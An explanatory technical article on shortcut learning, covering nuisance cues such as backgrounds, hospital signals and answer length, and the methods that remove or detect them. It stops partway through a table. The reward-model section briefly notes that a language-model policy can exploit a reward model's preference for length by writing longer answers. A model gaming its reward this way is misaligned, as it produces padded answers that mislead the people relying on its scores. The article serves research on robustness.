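# Removing known nuisance cues before training versus detecting shortcuts afterwards

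## What is a nuisance cue, and when does it become a shortcut?

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning model predicts from a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data but has no bearing on the task. A chest X-ray classifier may rely on the hospital's metal marker instead of the lungs, and a model that scores written answers may give longer ones higher scores. Broadly, developers can either prevent the model from using a feature they already distrust, or train it as usual and then look for what it relies on. Researchers also discuss the problem under the names "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour", the last after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of its questioners.

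### The bird and the background

The usual textbook case is a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for this task in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto scenes from another, using oceans and lakes for water and two kinds of forest for land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The 240 exceptions among the 4,795 images are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

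A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of those training images correctly. For this task, the background is a *nuisance cue*, a feature of the input that should not affect the prediction. The bird is the *core feature*, which should determine the prediction. If a trained model relies on the background because the background predicted the label in the training data, it has become a *shortcut*. A dataset can therefore contain many nuisance cues even if a particular model uses none of them as shortcuts.

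Which feature is the nuisance depends on the task and can't be determined from the images alone. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that someone sorting the same pictures by habitat would need the background and have to ignore the bird. The survey also separates cues that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend time near water) from cues that data collection introduces, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

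### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of their data. The test images then have the same 95% pattern as the training images, so the background rule works on both.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated this point with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) could each have separated the original images, so no test on similar images could show which rule the network used. The paper mostly drew together failures that researchers had been reporting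 separately, including classifiers that missed cows on beaches and a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital and relied on how common the disease was there.

The usual remedy on the measurement side is *worst-group accuracy*. One sorts the test examples into groups, one for each combination of label and cue value, computes the accuracy in each group and reports the lowest:

WGA = min over groups g of Acc(g)

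This requires *group labels*, annotations that record each example's cue value. Sagawa and colleagues used *standard training* (empirical risk minimisation), which minimises average error on the training data without correcting for shortcuts. Their network reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% in the worst group.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) separates the two sources of evidence by testing a model already trained on Waterbirds on three versions of 1,000 test images: complete, bird only, and background only. The table shows the model's accuracy on each version alongside the group sizes in the training data. The weighted average is the accuracy the model would have on each version if the test data had the same mix of groups as the training set.

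| Group | Training images | Whole picture | Bird only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 97.6% | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.5% | 78.1% | 30.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 77.0% | 84.1% | 34.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 98.2% | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Weighted average | | 96.5% | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| Worst group | | 70.5% | 78.1% | 30.3% |

On data mixed like the training set, the background alone scores slightly higher than the bird alone, so judging by the average would make the background seem the better evidence. The separation between bird and background is rough because the masks came from the model's own preprocessing, but imprecise edges are unlikely to explain a 48-point gap in the worst group.

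The average also depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weight them by their proportions in the training set, but half of each kind of bird in the Waterbirds test set appears on each background. The model in the table scores 96.5% with the training weights and 84.7% as a plain average over the 1,000 images, so averages from different papers are often not comparable.

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) report that leaving the 240 exceptions out of standard training lowered average accuracy from 93.6% to 68.4% and worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 33.4%. They also tested large general-purpose models with no training on the task. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP, which matches images to text, and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model they prompted to ignore the background. Both models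 did better on a benchmark of dog breeds in varied scenery, so broad pretraining helps in some cases but is not reliable.

### Why training settles on the easy feature

The bird determines the label in every training image, while the background matches the label in only 95% of them, so it is not obvious why a network would use the background at all.

Whether a model relies on a cue depends on more than the cue's reliability. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. In one of the paper's synthetic datasets, the core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and the competing feature 85%, but the competing feature's signal was 64 times as strong, and the networks still relied on it. In another experiment,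 each image held a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and an image network favoured the larger shape even when it was less reliable. Similarly, the background usually covers more of a photograph than the animal does.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* that even a simple model can learn a shortcut when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always equalled the label. Another, the nuisance cue, agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the rest were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was under 40% on test data in which the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

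Their explanation is based on the *margin*, the amount by which a model's score falls on the correct side of the decision boundary. When a linear model can fit the data perfectly, standard training drives it towards the solution that clears a fixed margin on every example with the smallest possible weights. A small weight on a large cue produces a large margin on the 90% of examples where the cue is right. The model fits the remaining 10% using noise specific to those examples, which doesn't help it classify new ones. Training error therefore reaches zero even though the model relies on the cue. Similarly, the Waterbirds network fitted its training images perfectly but misclassified four in ten new images from the worst group.

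A cue can also become a shortcut because the network learns it first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network whose core feature depends on whether two inputs differ, while the nuisance cue is a single input. The paper proves that the network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. Once the cue is enough to classify most examples correctly by a comfortable margin, the training signal weakens and learning of the core feature stalls. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the cue agrees with the label and to 0 on examples where it contradicts the label. The proof assumes that the contradicting examples become vanishingly rare. When they remain a fixed share of the data, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature, though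 without forgetting the cue.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives that training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while the random noise of small batches favours core features. However, LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof concerns small-batch training, so small batches do not always prevent shortcuts. More data may not prevent them either. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict that a learner moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once the better fit outweighs the extra complexity. By the same reasoning, a larger dataset can also lead the learner to adopt a complicated cue that is just as unreliable as the simple shortcut.

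### What ignoring a cue means

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the requirement an exact form. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to a cue if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of the cue.

X(z) is the input we would have seen if the cue had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. For a photograph of a duck on a lake, X(lake) is the photograph itself, and X(forest) is the same duck in the same pose in front of trees. An invariant classifier gives the same output for both.

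Anyone can produce both versions of a Waterbirds image by pasting the bird onto a different background. This is impossible with most data. If a patient was X-rayed on one scanner, for example, the image from the other scanner does not exist. Veitch and colleagues therefore note that ordinary data cannot directly confirm that a predictor is invariant. They derive statistical patterns that every invariant predictor must show, but a predictor can show them without being invariant. The practical substitute is a *stress test*, in which one edits the cue in real examples and checks whether the prediction changes.

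"All else left as it was" is less simple than it sounds, because a cue can influence other parts of the input. Veitch and colleagues give the example of product reviews, where an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. Invariance also doesn't measure a classifier's quality, since one that labels every picture "landbird" satisfies the equation. Guarantees about performance under new conditions depend on how the data arose.

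### Two orders of work

*Designing out* means making a model ignore a named cue, and it begins before there is a model to inspect:

1. Name the cue.
2. Block it, by transforming every input so that the cue is absent or constant, by editing training examples so that it no longer goes with the label, or by choosing an architecture that cannot use it.
3. Train the model.
4. Test it on examples where the cue changes or contradicts the label.

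As an example of the architectural route, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut in the stars-and-moons problem, because it applies the same filters at every position in an image.

*Post-hoc detection* starts from a finished model:

1. Train on the data as they are.
2. Find out which features drive the predictions, for instance from groups with unusual error rates, from edited inputs or from the model's internal activity.
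3. Decide which of those features are nuisances.
4. Repair the model or train a new one.

Removing known nuisance cues before training does not protect against a cue that nobody thought of, such as a photographer's signature. Detection can find the signature, but it needs some way to tell bad cues from good ones. A method may show that a prediction depends on the background, but someone who knows the task still has to decide whether it should.

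Many projects do both in turn, detecting a cue in one model and then changing how they train the next to remove it. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a model and measured its bias on a benchmark. They then estimated how each training example contributed to that bias, reweighted the examples and trained again. This process addresses only the cues it detects, and a model may have others.

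### Reward models

Wang and colleagues were working on a *reward model*, a model trained on human preferences to score answers. Developers use the scores to train or select the outputs of a language model. The training data consist of *preference pairs*: two answers to one prompt, with a record of which was preferred. Most reward models turn scores into preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula:

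P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A is short and correct and scores 2, while B is long and wrong and scores 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is σ(1), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Now suppose the model also gives B 1.5 points for its length. The difference becomes −0.5 and the probability falls to about 38%, so the model ranks the wrong answer higher.

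Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, so any feature correlated with being chosen can raise an answer's score. Length is one such feature. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the longer answer was chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. This pattern is far weaker than the 95% in Waterbirds, but reward models trained on such data still developed a strong correlation between length and score.

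RM-Bench provides the counterpart of worst-group accuracy here. It presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. Before any correction, Wang and colleagues' reward model picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 70.6% when the two styles matched, and 42.4% when the incorrect answer was more elaborate, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

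Length is harder to treat as a nuisance than a pasted background, because the extra words in a longer answer sometimes make it better. Unlike a bird classifier, a reward model is also used to train a language model, called the *policy*, to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model favors length, the policy can exploit this by writing more.

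## Can the cue be removed from the input?

The most direct way to design out a nuisance cue is *input normalisation*, which transforms every input so that the cue is absent or constant. Developers apply the same transformation T to the training data and to everything the model receives later. It succeeds if

T(X(z)) = T(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of the cue.

The lake and forest pictures of the duck then become identical, so any model that receives only the transformed picture treats them alike. This counterfactual invariance is guaranteed for any architecture and training set, without group labels.

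### Masking, standardising and rewriting

Masking suits cues that occupy a known place. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, prepared chest X-rays in three steps:

1. A segmentation network, which assigns pixels to organs, outlines the lungs.
2. A program crops the image to the smallest rectangle that contains both lungs.
3. Black patches cover the top two corners, where marks from the equipment most often appear. Every image gets the same patches, so the patches carry no information.

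A stricter version blacks out everything beyond the outline of the organs.

Colour is spread over the whole image, so developers standardise it instead. Laboratories stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns the surrounding cytoplasm pink. The resulting shades differ between hospitals, as the review *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* describes. *Stain normalisation* matches each image to a reference slide. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) compares the two usual methods. Reinhard normalisation works on one lightness channel and two colour channels, and gives each the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the reference:

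x′ = (x − μ_image) · σ_ref / σ_image + μ_ref

Suppose a pixel has lightness 60 in an image with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. It lies one standard deviation above the mean, so matching the image to a reference with mean 70 and standard deviation 5 changes the pixel's lightness to 75. Macenko normalisation estimates how much of each stain every pixel contains, then recolours the image with the reference stains. ComBat, a method from gene-expression research, applies a similar idea to whole sites. It removes each hospital's typical shift and scale, usually from numerical features extracted from the images.

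In text, a program can replace every name with the same placeholder or delete the symbols that mark headings, bold type and bullet points. But pronouns may still reveal the gender that a name indicated, and a former bulleted list still reads as a run of short parallel phrases.

Normalisation therefore works only if developers can locate the cue and the cue leaves no trace elsewhere in the input. Masks can leave such a trace too. If a segmentation network cuts out birds less cleanly against trees than against water, a ragged edge indicates trees. Masks can also remove useful evidence. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), tight lung masks consistently lowered performance, which suggests that the surrounding tissue helps with diagnosis.

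### Chest X-rays with and without the lungs

One can test for traces of the cue by training a second classifier to predict it from the cleaned image. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained detectors on merged X-ray collections, and the COVID-19 images usually all came from one collection, so a network could score well by recognising the collection. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, covered the centre of each image with a black square, hiding most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four collections the image came from.

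They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. For every pair of collections, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999. Equalising the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions barely changed the range, which became 0.92 to 0.997. They also trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, again with the lungs removed, and tested them on a collection absent from training. The AUC was only 0.36 to 0.68, so the networks had learned little that carried over to new sources.

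Keeping only the lungs and the structures around them does not remove the cue either. Dack and Dai sampled 100,000 images from each of four large collections and gave them all the same file format, compression and size. With only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels visible, their best network identified which collection an image came from with about 99% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. With only the outlines of the organs, accuracy was still 89%. Dack and Dai suggest that the outlines may reflect differences between the patient populations. The segmentation network may also draw slightly different outlines on images from different collections.

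*Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) tested how well networks predict disease from chest X-rays with parts of the image hidden. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a box over the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view. Networks trained on complete images did better when tested on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. Some of this performance may be legitimate, because fluid around the lungs can show outside a lung mask, but the pneumonia result is harder to explain that way.

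The same researchers had a more encouraging result with photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. The AUC was 0.68 for complete photographs, 0.78 for the disc alone and 0.58 with the disc masked out. Masking everything except the core feature seems to have helped here, although the dataset had only 1,345 images.

### Hospitals remain recognisable after stain normalisation

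Most recent work in digital pathology uses *foundation models*, large pretrained networks that turn a small piece of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers then train a small classifier for each diagnosis on these embeddings. In most of the ten models tested in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), the embeddings grouped by hospital more clearly than by biological class.

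Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, measured how well stain normalisation removes institution-specific signals. They trained classifiers to predict the institution from the embeddings of three models, using breast images from 13 institutions and colon images from nine.

| Model | Breast, original | Breast, normalised | Colon, original | Colon, normalised |
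|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 67.5% | 50.0% | 66.0% | 56.1% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 73.7% | 57.9% | 64.4% | 54.4% |
| Virchow | 56.3% | 47.1% | 53.7% | 54.9% |

Normalisation lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons, but accuracy stayed well above the 8% and 11% expected from uniform guessing. The true baseline is somewhat higher, because always naming the largest contributor would beat uniform guessing.

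This information can greatly reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues also built training sets in which each institution supplied only one type of tumour, then reversed the pairing in the test set. Accuracy at separating two soft-tissue cancers fell from 92–95% to 22–39%. For two lung cancers it fell from 92–94% to 77–80%, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar reversal with and without stain normalisation. In their most extreme training set, all the normal tissue came from one Dutch hospital and all the tumour tissue from another. Without normalisation, the foundation models' AUC on the reversed test set was close to zero, meaning they ranked nearly every tumour-normal pair the wrong way round. Macenko normalisation improved the results but did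 not solve the problem, and Reinhard normalisation did worse. On lung slides, no foundation model had an AUC above 0.5 in the most extreme case, even with normalisation.

Their alternative is a more drastic normalisation. A general-purpose language model that accepts images describes the tissue in words, with instructions to mention cell shape and tissue structure but not colour or brightness. A text encoder then turns the description into an embedding. On the Dutch slides, this method stayed nearly perfect even under full reversal. On the lung slides, it lost accuracy as the correlation grew, though less than the other models.

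Colour normalisation falls short partly because hospitals also differ in their scanners and tissue processing. In *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on one batch of slides failed on a second batch cut from the same tissue blocks at another time, even after stain normalisation. Patient populations also differ between hospitals, but they cannot explain this failure because both batches came from the same patients. Normalisation can also change more than the colour. *SemaNorm* (2026) reports that conventional normalisation methods shift the embeddings even of models that are robust to staining, and proposes a method trained to preserve the shapes of cells.

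Site harmonisation has a mixed record. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* calls ComBat promising for pathology, but a broader test was less favourable. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on slides from two hospitals. They raised the association between hospital and diagnosis, measured by Cramér's V, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) in the training set and kept it at 0 in the test set. Accuracy generally fell as the association grew. ComBat lowered their combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. One likely reason is that when diagnosis and hospital are associated, the average difference between hospitals is partly a difference between diseases, and ComBat may remove both.

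*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues studied 20 foundation models and found that accuracy still dropped across hospitals even after both stain normalisation and batch correction.

### Traces of the camera

To mask a cue, people must first be able to see it. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and file processing leave in the pixels of ordinary photographs. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, category is only very weakly associated with JPEG compression settings (Cramér's V = 0.047), yet networks trained on ImageNet still encode those settings.

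The researchers measure *prediction* by freezing a network and training a linear classifier on its features to identify how an image was processed. They measure *interference* by having the network categorise a test image by finding similar reference images. They process the reference images so that either the correct matches or the incorrect ones share the test image's processing settings, and record the difference in accuracy.

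A controlled experiment assigned each category one of 22 JPEG settings and varied the share of training images saved with their category's setting. As the share rose, the network became better at predicting JPEG compression, and interference increased. The network also became better at predicting resizing, camera make and lens aperture, which the experiment had not tied to the categories. When the settings were random, its predictions of JPEG compression were close to chance.

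Saving every training image in the same way, the obvious normalisation, did not stop a network from detecting JPEG compression and resizing. Stojnić and colleagues trained the network on AI-generated pictures with identical high-quality JPEG settings. It still predicted compression correctly 29.9% of the time (chance is 16.7%) and resizing 61.6% of the time (chance is 33.3%). Interference was 2.0 and 6.1 percentage points respectively. These figures are similar to those for ordinary ImageNet training.

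They suggest that image generators reproduce the traces in their own training photographs. Another possible explanation is that a network never learns to ignore a setting that never varies during training. This would fit the much better result with random settings, and is a reason to normalise the inputs when the network is used as well as during training.

They then tried two other remedies on a network trained on the original ImageNet. One randomly altered colours and added blur and greyscale during training. The other added a layer to the finished network and trained it to make the JPEG settings hard to predict.

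| Measure | Chance | Standard training | Altered training images | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG prediction | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing prediction | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| JPEG interference (points) | | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Resizing interference (points) | | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Category accuracy | | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

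Together the remedies removed most of the interference but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The added layer was trained using only JPEG settings, yet it also reduced sensitivity to resizing, so a remedy aimed at one trace can weaken others.

### Removing a cue after the model has learned it

Timing matters too. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied classifiers that had trained with the cue present. They ran each image through the network alongside a version without the cue. At one layer at a time, they replaced the internal values at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run, and computed

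W = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue).

W is 1 if the replacement undid the cue's whole effect on the predicted class and 0 if it undid none. W was high in the early layers and later collapsed, because the cue's influence had spread to other parts of the network. The collapse happened in 86–93% of cases on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a similar benchmark with two nuisance cues. The median collapse came 57–66% of the way through the network.

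The paper's subtitle states that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", which refers to removal inside the network. The result does not show that a classifier can use a cue that was never in its input. If anything, it favours removing cues before the first layer.

Wang and Lu also tried removing the cue from the input of these already trained classifiers. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 75.8% to 85.7%, while average accuracy fell from 96.8% to 94.1%. On images where the cue agreed with the label, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. Part of the loss may have occurred because the classifiers had trained on complete pictures and the edited ones were unfamiliar. Wang and Lu's own method, which corrects the classifier's internal values at a layer chosen for each image, reached 93.8% in the worst group and 96.3% on average.

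### Length in spoken English tests

Some cues cannot be deleted because they are not in any one part of the input. Automated markers of spoken English predict an examiner's score from a recording or its transcript. Neither input has a length field that a developer could remove, yet every answer has a length, and cutting all answers to the same size would discard content from the longer ones. A marker that relies on length can be cheated. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to fool an essay marker in which the most successful entry repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. The machine gave it the top score, and the human reader gave it the lowest.

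Gao and colleagues used rank correlation, where 1 means an identical ordering, to compare how strongly human and machine scores rise with length. The correlation with word count was 0.66 for human scores and 0.87 for scores from a model trained on transcripts. The correlation with speaking time was 0.45 for human scores and 0.71 for scores from a model trained on audio.

They interpret these gaps as over-reliance, but part of the gap is expected. Human scores contain random variation that a model's predictions lack, which weakens the human scores' correlation with other variables. If a model's scores are well calibrated and it can work out the word count, its correlation with length should be roughly the human scores' correlation with length divided by the model's agreement with the human scores. For the transcript model that is 0.66 / 0.76, or 0.87, which is what they observed. A general-purpose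 language model that wasn't trained on the task provides better evidence of over-reliance. It agreed with the human scores almost as well, at 0.755, but its correlation with word count was only 0.73.

Since they could not delete length, they changed the training objective to minimise

L = −ρ(predicted score, human score) + λ · ρ(predicted score, length),

where ρ is rank correlation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ of about 0.13 for transcripts and 0.17 for audio, the models' correlation with length matched the human level. The transcript model remained competitive, and the audio model lost a moderate amount of accuracy. Larger penalties reduced the correlation further but made the scores less accurate. The human level is a sensible target because fluent speakers do tend to say more, so a score with no relation to length would be wrong.

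### How to check a normalisation

The basic check is to see whether a new classifier can predict the cue from the cleaned inputs:

1. Choose data in which every value of the cue is equally common within each label.
2. Clean the inputs exactly as for the real task.
3. Train several kinds of classifier to predict the cue, keeping each person's data on one side of the split between training and test.
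4. Compare their accuracy with chance and with the accuracy on uncleaned inputs.

Balancing matters because the core feature may predict the cue. In the Waterbirds training set, a classifier given only a perfect cut-out of the bird could still guess the background correctly 95% of the time, because most waterbirds are on water.

Accuracy near chance shows only that the classifiers tested did not detect the cue. On Dack and Dai's organ outlines, one architecture scored 61% and another 89%, so a developer who tried only the weaker one would have underestimated the leak.

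Accuracy above chance in predicting the cue from the cleaned inputs shows that the inputs still differ between values of the cue. The difference may be a leftover trace of the cue, or it may be a real difference between the groups, for instance if one hospital treats older patients. Paired data, such as two scans of the same slide, can distinguish these explanations.

Even a real trace need not affect the task, since a model can encode a cue without using it. After both of Stojnić and colleagues' remedies, the network's features still predicted the JPEG setting 24.7% of the time, well above chance, but interference was only 0.3 points. The harm from a trace can also change with the training data. Carretero and colleagues used the same frozen foundation models throughout, so the embeddings held the same information about the hospital, but that information did more harm when the hospital predicted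 the diagnosis better in training. To find out whether a model uses a leftover trace, one has to examine the model itself, with a stress test or with data that reverse the cue's correlation with the label.

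## Can edited training examples teach a model to ignore the cue?

If developers cannot remove a cue from the input, they can change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. *Counterfactual data augmentation* adds edited copies of training examples, each with one chosen feature changed. The name covers two kinds of edit, which teach a model different things.

### Changing the cue or changing the answer

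Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and most of the horror films in its training data got bad reviews. The genre is a nuisance cue and the reviewer's opinion is the core feature.

A *label-keeping* edit changes the cue but not the label. For example, "a gripping horror film" becomes "a gripping romantic film", and both versions are labelled positive. Such pairs teach the model *invariance*, which here means giving the same answer when only the genre changes.

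A *label-flipping* edit changes the core feature. For example, "a gripping horror film" becomes "a tedious horror film", and the label changes from positive to negative. Such pairs teach the model *sensitivity* to the words that express the opinion.

Label-flipping edits also break the link with genre. If 100 reviews mention horror, 80 of them negative and 20 positive, flipping each one adds 80 positive and 20 negative copies, so the word now appears 100 times under each label. Anything the editor leaves alone becomes equally common under both labels, so the editor doesn't need to know that genre is a problem. But any evidence of the reviewer's opinion that the editor misses is balanced in the same way. Label-keeping edits avoid this, but they only work on a cue that somebody has identified.

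### Training on the pairs

The procedure is similar for both kinds of edit:

1. Generate the copies, using human editors, a word-swapping program, a language model or an image generator.
2. Check that each copy has the right label and that nothing else important changed.
3. Mix the copies with the original examples and train.
4. Optionally, add a penalty based on how the model's predictions differ within each pair.

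For label-keeping pairs, the penalty discourages any difference. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) proposed one called counterfactual logit pairing, to stop classifiers reacting to words for identity groups. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) writes the full training objective as

Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|.

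The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second term, g is the model's score before conversion to a probability, x′ runs over the edited copies of x, and λ is again the penalty's strength. If the horror review scores 1 and its romantic copy scores 3, the model correctly classifies both as positive, but the penalty still adds 2λ to the loss. The penalty doesn't use the label, so it can also apply to unlabelled text.

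For label-flipping pairs the predictions should differ, so the penalty has to work the other way. *PACT* (2026) uses one that falls as the gap between the two predictions grows. With two labels, let s be the model's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative". The penalty is

log(1 + e^(m − d)), where d = s(positive version) − s(negative version)

and m is the desired gap. If the model adds 3 to s for every romantic film, both versions of the review gain 3 and d stays the same. The model therefore can't reduce this penalty by learning which genres usually get good reviews.

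### Hand-edited reviews and sentence pairs

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to edit film reviews so that the opposite label fit. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker turned "worst" into "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%.

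A small network trained on 1,700 ordinary reviews scored 79.3% on ordinary test reviews but only 55.7% on edited ones. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" were strong predictors in simple linear models until the training data included the edited copies. The table shows results for BERT, a pretrained language model, with the number of training reviews held equal.

| Test data | 3,400 ordinary reviews | 1,700 ordinary and 1,700 edited |
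|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The gain on edited reviews is weak evidence, because the same process produced the training and test edits. The last three rows are more convincing, since nobody edited those texts.

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for *natural language inference*, in which a model decides whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The people who wrote the original dataset, SNLI, often produced contradictions by adding a negation, so a model can guess many labels without the premise. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on ordinary test data after training on 8,300 unedited examples, but 44.0% when most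 of the 8,300 were edited, so the edits had removed much of the shortcut. The same change in training data raised the accuracy of BERT, which was given both sentences, from 55.4% to 67.1% on edited pairs but lowered it from 77.8% to 73.5% on ordinary ones.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, on the same edited pairs and tested it on MNLI, an inference dataset drawn from ten other sources of text. Training on the edited data gave better results than training on the 1,700 original pairs alone, but no better than training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On a version of the test with "and false is not true" added to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the hypothesis's truth, the edited data gave worse results than either alternative.

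Huang and colleagues noted that the edited dataset had only 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one, because each edited example repeats most of its original. They saw no obvious value in paying for such edits as training data if editing an example takes as long as writing a new one.

### Why partial edits can do harm

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers two explanations, the first being that a model learns to neglect core features that nobody edited. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, or by changing "two children" to "three children". If every editor changes the verb, the number stays the same under both labels and seems irrelevant to the label.

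They made the argument precise with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1. The core features have average values yμ_r and the nuisance cues have average values yμ_s, both with independent noise of variance 1. The vectors μ_r and μ_s each have length 1, so cue and core are equally informative in training. Fitting by least squares gives the following weights:

| Training data | Edited core features | Unedited core features | Nuisance cues |
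|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | μ_r / 3 | μ_s / 3 |
| All core features edited | μ_r / 2 | – | 0 |
| Some core features edited | μ_r1 / (1 + t) | 0 | 0 |

Here μ_r1 is the part of μ_r that belongs to the edited features, and t = ‖μ_r1‖² is the edited share of the core signal. Editing all the core features gives the ideal model, which ignores the cue even though the edits don't change it. But every unedited feature becomes uncorrelated with the label, because it appears once with the original label and once with the opposite label.

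To compare the models, take the average squared difference between each model's predictions and the ideal model's, on test data where the cue carries no information. Without edits this error is 1/6, or about 0.17. With partial edits it is

(1 − t) / (2(1 + t)).

If the edits cover a quarter of the core signal, the error is 0.30, which is higher than with no edits. The error equals the no-edit error at t = 1/2 and reaches zero when the edits cover the whole core signal. The published proof puts the threshold at about 0.767 because it omits the correlation between edited and unedited core features. Including that correlation lowers the threshold to 1/2 but does not change the conclusion. *PairCFR* (2024) makes a similar argument for the loss that most classifiers use. A feature shared by both members of a pair does not help separate their predictions, so training does little to strengthen it.

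Joshi and He then sorted the hand-made inference edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 copies with one type of edit, and compared it with a model trained on the same number of unedited examples.

| Training data | Tested on insertions | Tested on word replacements | Tested on negations |
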